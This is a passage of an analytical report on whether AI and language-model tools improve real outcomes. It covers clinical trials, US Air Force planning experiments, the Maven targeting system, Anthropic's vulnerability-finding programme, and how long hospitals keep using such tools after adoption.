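The error rates help explain why fewer mistakes had so little visible effect. The published reductions imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. Yet about 96 per cent of the patients who answered the call felt better within days, so most of these errors cannot have prevented short-term recovery. Some were omissions, such as missing advice to the patient. Many illnesses in primary care also clear up whatever the clinician does, as Alastair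 Denniston, a co-author of the later trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Patients' own reports can make bad treatment look better than good treatment. In the earlier study, 7.9 per cent of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 per cent of those who received only appropriate ones. A patient who wants an antibiotic for a cold may be more satisfied with a clinician who prescribes one.

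A rough calculation suggests that the later trial had little chance of confirming a realistic benefit. If treatment failure fell by the same 13 per cent as treatment errors, it would go from 2.0 to about 1.75 per cent. By the formula above, detecting that fall would take about 96,000 patients, roughly ten times as many as the trial enrolled. The trial's estimate of a fall of nearly a quarter may therefore be too high as well as uncertain.

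The trial also differed from the earlier study in ways that probably reduced the tool's measured effect. Agweyu and colleagues wanted to see how the tool worked in routine care, so they added no incentives to use it. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so many clinicians in its control group had probably used some version of the tool before. Korom and colleagues found that users learned from it. The share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were avoiding mistakes before the tool could warn them. If clinicians in the control group had kept some of those habits, the trial would have compared current users with former ones.

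An improvement was also hard to show at Penda because it already audited its clinicians' work, and an earlier set of automatic reminders, built without AI, had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent. The language-model tool might help more in a clinic with weaker supervision, but such a clinic would probably also struggle to provide the computers, complete notes and coaching the tool needs.

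### Trials elsewhere

Few researchers have tested language models in real care. For *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* (2025), Artsi, Sorin and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies published up to April 2025 and found four that met their criteria. They excluded simulations and articles not in English, so they may have missed some. Two of the four studies reported results for patients, which were positive in both.

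A randomised trial with 2,164 outpatients at two medical centres compared reception nurses working alone with nurses working alongside a chatbot that knew the site's procedures. Patients helped by both a nurse and the chatbot rated their satisfaction at 3.91, compared with 3.39 for those who saw only a nurse. They had to repeat questions in 3.2 per cent of cases instead of 14.4 per cent, and negative emotions were less common. Satisfaction is a benefit to patients, but the trial did not test whether their health improved. The task also suited a model unusually well, because a clear answer about where to go or what to bring is useful as soon as the patient hears it.

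The other study came closer to measuring health. It covered 244 people in group therapy for depression or anxiety in the United Kingdom. Some used a GPT-4 app between sessions, and others used standard worksheets. The dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower among app users, and more of them recovered. Artsi and colleagues do not describe any random assignment, so the app users may have been more motivated from the start. Only 19.3 per cent of them were still engaging with the app by the sixth week. A randomised trial would still be worthwhile, because the app worked directly with patients and could affect whether they keep attending, which is known to matter.

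The remaining two studies measured the work of staff. In one, clinicians used a model's draft replies for about 20 per cent of patients' messages. They reported less exhaustion but spent about as long on their inboxes as before. In the other, a model cut the time needed to copy data from records by 80.7 per cent. A hospital may value either result even if patients' health does not change.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 187 studies of language models in eye care up to November 2024. Of these, 176 measured accuracy, 63 compared models with human performance, 45 definitely used data from real patients, and only four tested a model in real care.

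The searches for both reviews ended before the Kenyan trial began. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials published in 2026. One tested a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist, and the other tested a primary care chatbot designed with the community that would use it. In both, as in the earlier reception trial, the model supports patients directly instead of checking a clinician's work.

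## What have trials in defence, aviation and infrastructure security shown?

The public evidence on military planning and software security is mostly weaker than the randomised trial in Kenya. It comes mainly from short experiments run by the service that wants the tools, from commanders' statements, and from running counts of work done. Some of the reported gains are very large, but it is often hard to tell what difference they made outside the experiment or the count.

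### Planning an air attack

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In DASH-2, held in summer 2025, six companies and one military software team built tools to match weapons to targets. A general on the project told reporters that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also reports that not all of the tools' plans would have worked.

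The errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports the general's example of a plan that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor but ignores the cloud over the target. A planner who does not know the weapon well could easily approve such a plan.

The service's own account was more positive. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. The two accounts are compatible, because staff make mistakes too. But a tool that makes errors at the same rate as people and produces far more plans will produce far more bad ones. Two of the companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30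 per cent of those were invalid, each tool produced about 90 invalid solutions per problem.

That matters less if the tools rank valid plans first. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that the tools ranked their recommendations, so the most useful figure would be how often the top-ranked plan was valid, which Henley does not give.

DASH-3, in autumn 2025, used harder problems, such as relocating aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

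The 97 per cent is the top score among seven teams, and the best of several results is partly luck. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had a 90 per cent chance of being valid, at least one tool would get 29 or 30 right about three times in four. Such luck could not explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but the other tools may have done much worse than the winner, and the Air Force account omits their scores.

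The human score is also a poor guide to how well staff normally plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* explains that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under time pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the winning tool had converted the same material into a form its software could read, but the comparison leaves out that human work.

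DASH-3 also left open whether the tools had overcome the weakness seen in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. As in the air traffic control benchmark, no aircraft carried out the proposals that were graded.

Some of the tools probably used language models, since the Air Force officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, warned that such models may hallucinate when given military jargon. He said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3. The Air Force did not name the companies, and Henley does not identify which tools used language models, so the results apply to AI planning software in general. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

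### One fast step in a long process

In the Air Force's model of planning, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can execute. How much a faster step helps depends on how much of the total time it used to take. Suppose the steps follow one another, and one of them takes up a fraction f of the original time. If that step becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

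speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The term 1 − f is the time spent on everything else, which stays the same, and f/s is the time the faster step now takes.

In a hypothetical four-hour planning cycle, the step timed in DASH-2 would take 16 of the 240 minutes, so f is 0.067. The tool cut that step from 960 seconds to eight, so s is 120. The formula gives 1/(0.933 + 0.0006), or 1.07. The cycle falls from 240 minutes to about 224, a saving of 6.6 per cent. An instant tool would save 6.7 per cent, so a faster model could add almost nothing.

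The result is very different when the same 120-fold improvement applies to a larger part of the cycle:

| Share of the four hours that becomes 120 times as fast | New length of the cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 224 minutes | 1.07 |
| 25% | 181 minutes | 1.3 |
| 50% | 121 minutes | 2.0 |
| 80% | 50 minutes | 4.8 |
| 95% | 14 minutes | 17 |

Checking a tool's output can use up a small time saving. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, the tool's seven extra plans take 14 minutes to check, leaving the cycle less than two minutes shorter than before. The officer could check only the three highest-ranked plans, but would then lose most of the benefit of having ten.

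The formula also leaves out some benefits. A better plan may need less correction later. A faster step can also matter whatever its share of a normal planning cycle. If a target will move in five minutes, a 16-minute process finishes too late, but an eight-second one may be decisive.

The Air Force has since tried to speed up more of the process. In May 2026 it ran an experiment that joined the steps of identifying what is in the area, matching available forces to it, and generating courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the tools. By the formula, a fivefold speed-up is possible only if the automated steps had taken at least 80 per cent of the time. That is plausible for three joined steps, but the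 speed-up is one officer's estimate, and a week's practice may account for some of it. The analysis was unfinished when DefenseScoop reported. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes successful teamwork in a later DASH experiment but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

### Warnings for aircrew

In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, American special operations aircrew used an AI tool that sped up what may have been most of the process of getting them intelligence about threats to their aircraft. This intelligence often came from Top Secret sources, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to prepare it and get it to crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a Senate committee in May that a small team had built software that converted the relevant data to a lower classification and put it in the cockpit in two or three seconds (reported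 in Seck (2026), *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

A large effect is believable. An aircraft flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, so a warning that arrives that late may describe a danger the crew has already met. If the warning arrives in time, the crew only has to turn away.

Conley said his command has data indicating that the tool saved many aircraft in 60 days. He did not give the data or explain how the command estimated what would have happened without the tool. Some crews would have avoided the threat anyway or flown past it unharmed. It is also unclear whether a language model was involved, because Conley spoke only of AI tools and "bots".

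### Counting targets

The same war's best-known AI system did use a language model. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for commanders, included Anthropic's Claude when the war began. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources, describes how Maven with Claude proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source said this had cut weeks of preparation to almost nothing. Just before the war, the government had announced that agencies must stop using Anthropic's products within six months, so later reports on Maven may concern a different model.

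People clearly use Maven. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command has it. Its output in the Iran war was also large. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

A count of targets is a process measure, in the terms used for the clinic trials. O'Connor, citing Axios, reports that by July the American commander in the region had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

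It would be unfair to blame Maven for the course of the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as designed, and political leaders chose the aims. But the target count does not show whether Maven helped achieve those aims, or how many targets the same staff would have struck without it.

Harm is equally hard to trace to the software. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Journalists citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software proposed the target, or whether planners working by hand from the same records would have made the same mistake.

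Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, argues that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a military then cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. Maven analyses the results of strikes, according to Anews. This may help, but an analysis that relies on the same outdated records that led to the strike may confirm the mistake.

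### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Software security offers much better figures, because people can count both the flaws a model finds and the repairs that follow. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code underpins much of the internet.

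The table combines the figures for open-source software from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
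| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The first row counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. It is therefore misleading to divide 629 by 37,966 and conclude that maintainers fixed fewer than 2 per cent of the flaws. The share of reported flaws that were fixed is a fairer measure, though the reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an independent check.

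In May Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November that period had long passed for the 1,596 flaws reported by May. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only about 39 per cent of them. Anthropic's other explanations still apply. It misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and many maintainers have more reports than they can handle, with some asking Anthropic to slow down.

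Between the two dates, reported flaws increased by about 150 a week and patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, clearing the remaining 4,458 reports would take nearly four years. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken and some fixes go uncounted. A model that found flaws twice as fast would not shorten it, and might lengthen it, because sorting reports takes maintainers' time away from writing patches.

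Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 of these reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By contrast, Anthropic's dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2 per cent. That figure covers only findings that outside security firms checked, and it counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Results from one project are weak evidence about the other 679, but both figures would help a maintainer decide how much time to set aside.

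Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for findings that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Claude's ratings would give an overloaded maintainer little help in choosing what to fix first.

### Where the fixes came quickly

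The same models led to many repairs when the organisation that received the reports owned the code and employed people to fix it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier collaboration with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search, but greater ability seems to have led to many more fixes there.

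Companies that used another Anthropic product to scan their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to ownership. A company can find and fix a flaw in its own code and release the patch itself, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who must first be convinced that the flaw is real. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to ownership.

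A patch makes a system safer only once operators install it, and Anthropic notes that its count of patches does not show whether they have. Some repairs would also have happened without the model. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, and this will probably happen more often the longer findings go unreported.

The figures on successful attacks, the outcome that matters, are ambiguous. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck infers that the flaws are less useful to attackers than Anthropic suggested. But private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them, so a successful programme would also result in few being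 exploited. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare attacks on similar software with and without the repairs.

Anthropic does report that Mythos Preview helped a bank in the project stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Like the example of Conley's aircraft, this is a single favourable case reported by people with a stake in the tool.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can use published records to find errors even when the publisher has an interest in the result. In September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its more detailed public ledger listed 202 as fixed, and Garrity noticed the mismatch. By November the figures were 629 and 217. VulnCheck and some press reports used the lower figure, which counts only flaws the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck has its own commercial interests because it sells information about vulnerabilities,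 but readers can compare its count with Anthropic's.

This cannot be done with the military figures, because the Air Force's summaries of DASH give percentages without the plans, the scoring or the number of attempts. Even the speed gain in DASH-2 varies between accounts. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain in plans per minute, and Ohlund spoke of recommendations 16 times as fast. The findings and single recommendation of the Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (February 2026) are classified, according to the report's listing.

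Officials have good reason for this secrecy, since a list of the targets a system tends to miss would help an enemy. But secrecy also lets them announce a success and keep a failure classified. A commander's statement that a tool saved aircraft is some evidence that it can do so, but little evidence of how often it does or whether other units tried similar tools without benefit.

A technique used in Anthropic's ledger could reduce this problem. While a flaw is still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of its description, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is unchanged. An armed force could likewise publish a hash of its evaluation plan before an exercise, then release the plan when it no longer needs to be secret. Outsiders would have to wait years to read the plan, but they could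 then check whether the force had chosen its measure of success before it saw the results.

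## Do the effects last after a successful trial?

Trials of language models usually run for weeks or months, but an operator may rely on a model for years. After a trial ends, people may stop using the model or get worse at working without it, and the supplier may withdraw it. The effect can also grow if staff need time to reorganise their work. Most of the published evidence comes from hospitals, few of which have tracked use for more than a year.

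### Who keeps using the model

Duke University's health system has published one of the few records of what happened after a successful trial. Its tool, Scout, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites a source for each claim. In a randomised trial in late 2025, Scout cut task time by 37.6 per cent, and its answers met the trial's standard for accuracy. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) then reports how many people kept using it. One month after the month they started, 59.8 per cent of users were active, compared with 47.5 per cent after three months and 45.9 per cent after six.

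Most of the people who stopped using the tool therefore did so early. But anyone who used it for one task in a month counted as active. The six-month figure also covers only the earliest users, many of whom had worked with the tool's developers before, and staff who joined later may behave differently.

Duke opened Scout to 8,306 clinicians in July 2026, and four weeks later about a quarter had taken the required course and used the tool. The trial measured the time saved on tasks done with Scout, so the total saving across Duke also depends on how many tasks clinicians use it for. If a quarter of clinicians used it for half of their record searches, total search time would fall by 4.7 per cent (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.376).

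A university hospital in Brussels built an assistant into its records software, using an open model on its own server. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that 18 of 28 physicians (64 per cent) used it daily in a one-month pilot, while five tried it and then stopped. The hospital then offered it to all physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it, 561 of them at least once a week. Average use fell from about 17 conversations per person in the pilot month to about three a month, but this comparison exaggerates the decline because many people joined partway through. The pilot physicians were volunteers, and Griot and colleagues think curiosity may explain some of their enthusiasm.

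The Brussels team recorded how often people used the assistant, what they used it for and how they rated its answers. It chose not to measure time saved or clinical outcomes, because that would have required a controlled study. The Duke study of later use did not assess clinical outcomes either. Continued use suggests that busy people find a tool worthwhile, but the benefit may still be small. Griot and colleagues cite Kaiser Permanente, an American health system that gave a note-writing tool to over 7,000 physicians and estimated that it saved 15,700 hours in a year, or a little over two hours per physician.

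Three other health systems followed use for a year or more:

- Rader, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, studied a general chatbot at Boston Children's Hospital for 14 months.
- Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied a tool that drafts notes from recorded conversations in 14 emergency departments of Inova, an American health system.
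- Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*, studied a similar tool at the Spanish hospital group Quirónsalud for 16 months.

| Health system | People counted | Share still using the tool | What counted as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 342 early users | 46% | At least one task in the sixth month |
| Brussels | 1,028 users | 55% | At least once a week |
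| Boston Children's | 823 users with six months' access | 56% | Use in three or more months |
| Inova | 414 clinicians, including some who never used it | 49% | Active about a year after launch |
| Quirónsalud | 7,147 clinicians who had ever used it | 62% | Active in the final month |

The definitions differ too much to rank the results. Inova's result is better than it looks, because only 20 of the 414 clinicians had stopped using the tool. Use also increased. During the main study, a typical user used the tool for 16 per cent of notes, but about a year later 77 per cent of active users used it for more than 40 per cent. Clinicians may be more likely to keep using a note-writing tool because every visit requires a note.

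Of 142 people in Boston who answered a survey about why they had stopped using the chatbot or never started, 51.4 per cent had not had time to explore it and 21.8 per cent could not work out how to use it. Only 5.6 per cent wanted better answers. A stronger model would apparently have persuaded few of them to use it, though only a tenth of those invited replied, and people who have barely tried a tool cannot judge its answers. Elsewhere the product was more clearly at fault. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, a study of an academic health system, lists errors, wordy drafts and edits that took longer than writing notes the old way among the reasons users stopped.

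An early advantage can also shrink as a tool reaches ordinary users. At Inova, the two or three clinicians in the first pilot finished their notes 8.6 hours sooner than their colleagues. After the full launch, the gap between notes written with and without the tool was 3.6 hours. With so few clinicians in the pilot, the drop could easily be due to chance, or the pilot clinicians may have been quick anyway.

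The tool may change as well. Duke removed Scout's shortcut for searching a patient's entire history because these searches cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search. Clinicians can still enter earlier dates by hand, but those who don't may miss an old drug reaction that the trial version would have found. Other changes made Scout safer. In April 2026, clinicians noticed that it sometimes added up doses incorrectly, so Duke instructed it to copy medication details word for word instead.

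### Skill and attention

People who work with a model every day may get worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where image-recognition software, not a language model, highlights possible polyps on a live video of the bowel. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, or 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that constant exposure to AI can make doctors less motivated and focused.

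Nobody assigned the colonoscopies at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That could mean skilled doctors have more skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall towards the average by chance.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial counted examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

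| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Adjusted odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The comparable odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, which lies outside both Norwegian intervals. Both studies may still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI in their other colonoscopies at the time, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, and may never have come to rely on it. The Polish comparison is closer to what an operator's staff would face in a sudden outage.

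A loss of unaided skill does not necessarily cancel the benefit of a tool. Suppose the tool improves detection by g percentage points when it is available, and that habitual use lowers detection by l points when it is not. If the tool is unavailable for a share a of cases, the average benefit is:

(1 − a) × g − a × l

Patients are better off on average as long as a, the share of cases in which the tool is missing, is less than g ÷ (g + l), where g is the gain when the tool is available and l is the loss when it is missing. With a gain of 5 points and a loss of 6, that limit is about 45 per cent of cases. A critical system can tolerate less of this loss, because its safety may depend on people who can take over during an outage.

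When reviewers pay less attention, they also miss more of a model's errors. If a model is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, 4 errors per 1,000 cases get through. If the reviewers catch only 60 per cent, 8 get through, although the model has not changed.

No equivalent of the Polish study exists for language models. The October 2026 review that describes it found direct evidence of lost skill in no other study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no sign that doctors simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. A program used to distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot did little better than chance. The trial did not test how the doctors performed once they no longer had the chatbot. Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from their tool, so a language model may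 also build skill.

In Brussels, users rated 5.8 per cent of the assistant's answers during the pilot and under 1 per cent afterwards. They may have been paying less attention, or they may have read the answers just as carefully and not bothered to rate them. Either way, the hospital now hears about fewer mistakes, and Griot and colleagues suggest checking a sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints.

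### When the supplier withdraws the model

An operator can also lose access to a model overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality on that scale. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company therefore disabled both models for every customer. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

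Customers could hardly have predicted this. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the White House had just issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls turned a voluntary framework into licensing in practice. The risk is greater for a hospital or power company outside the United States, because it would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.

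The outage lasted about 19 days, or 5 per cent of a year. A safety function that depended entirely on one of these models would have been unavailable for 5 per cent of that year's demands, assuming they were spread evenly. That would meet only the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1. SIL 2 allows less than four days of outage a year, and SIL 3 less than nine hours. An outage is obvious, so it is much less dangerous than a wrong answer if staff or another system can take over at once.

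The order covered only two models, so customers could switch to an older model or another company's. But operators can switch safely only if they have already tested the substitute with their own prompts, documents and checks. A second American supplier also gives less protection than it seems to, because one government order could stop both.

Ordinary retirement is less abrupt. Developers eventually stop hosting old models, but they usually give notice. The operator then has to test a replacement, because the evidence it has collected applies to the old version. If the notice period is six months and testing takes five, one failed test could leave the operator without an approved model.

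A model that runs on the operator's own machines avoids both problems, because the supplier cannot switch it off. The Brussels hospital paid $400,000 for its server, which it also uses for other projects, and Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could run on hardware costing less than $50,000. The operator may have to accept a less capable model, and it has to decide for itself when the model is out of date.

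### Gains that arrive late

A disappointing early result may mean that the gains have not arrived yet. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues that a broadly useful technology pays off only after firms invest in new processes, products and skills. National statistics largely miss these investments. While firms are making them, workers' time counts as a cost but the improved processes do not count as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later the investments start to pay off, and productivity growth looks faster than it is. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

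Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 patient visits a week. For ten weeks its staff spend 5 per cent of their time on training and redesigning their work around a model, so the clinic handles only 950 visits a week. After that it handles 1,030. It loses 500 visits in the first ten weeks and, at 30 extra visits a week, needs about 17 more weeks to make them up. A six-month trial would show almost no difference in total visits, although the clinic would gain about 1,500 a year from then on.

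The argument is about whole economies, and only part of it applies to a measure such as patients' recovery. Better processes may take time to help patients, but the records aren't missing any recoveries in the meantime.

Hospital evidence for such a curve is mixed. At Quirónsalud, visits with the note-writing tool were at first longer than visits without it. They were shorter for several months in mid-2025, and by the end of the year the two were about equal. Staff may have learned to use the tool better, but the group also updated the underlying models and thousands of clinicians joined, so the cause is unclear. *For the record*, a review of similar tools, cites one study in which after-hours paperwork rose at first and then fell, though people also reviewed the notes in that study. By contrast, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving that came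 early and barely grew, at about 65 seconds per patient in the first eight months and 73 seconds over a longer period.

### Telling a delayed effect from an absent one

Someone who expects a J-curve can explain away any disappointing result as too early. An operator can test this explanation by looking at the steps that come before the outcome. Patients may benefit later if clinicians are following good advice more often each month, but there is little reason to expect a late improvement if use and decisions stopped changing a year ago.

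The timing of an improvement also helps show what caused it. A hospital group could choose at random which sites get training and redesigned work first. If those sites improve before the others, these changes are probably the cause. If every site improves in the same week, a new version of the model is a more likely explanation.

The operator should follow the same people over time, because an average can rise when dissatisfied users leave. For example, a tool might save half its users four minutes per patient and slow the other half down by two, for an average saving of one minute. If everyone in the second half stops using it, the average saving among the remaining users rises to four minutes, although nobody has become better at using the tool.

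Finally, the operator should decide in advance how large an effect it expects and by when. The clinic in the example could predict 30 extra visits a week by week 20. If the confidence interval for weeks 20 to 40 runs from 5 fewer visits to 10 more, the predicted gain did not occur. If it runs from 40 fewer to 60 more, the clinic has not collected enough data to tell.

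## Does the gap close as models improve?

An operator whose trial showed little effect could wait for a better model, since the leading ones change every few months. People who follow AI closely disagree about whether waiting would help, although most agree on how fast models are improving.

### Three explanations

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work,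 reports in *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026) that in November 2026 a mathematician working with an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous of these problems.

Todd stops short of the natural conclusion that better models will soon close the gap. He had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and notes that there hasn't been one. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks events have clearly confirmed the first, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

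In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect rapid improvement, but think its effects on society will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change". Their example is that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who stop at that observation instead of asking whether drug testing could be made faster.

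OpenAI puts more of the responsibility on users. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. The company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said that employees give models tasks that are too small, such as a web search, or far too big (Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive has made a similar argument (The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*). Companies that sell models have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but it may still be right.

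If model ability is the main limit, outcomes should improve when an operator installs a better model and changes nothing else. If organisations are the main limit, outcomes should improve when the workflow or the rules change, even with the same model. If users are the main limit, training them to use the current model should be enough to improve outcomes.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence that better models close part of the gap. Its benchmark consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's.

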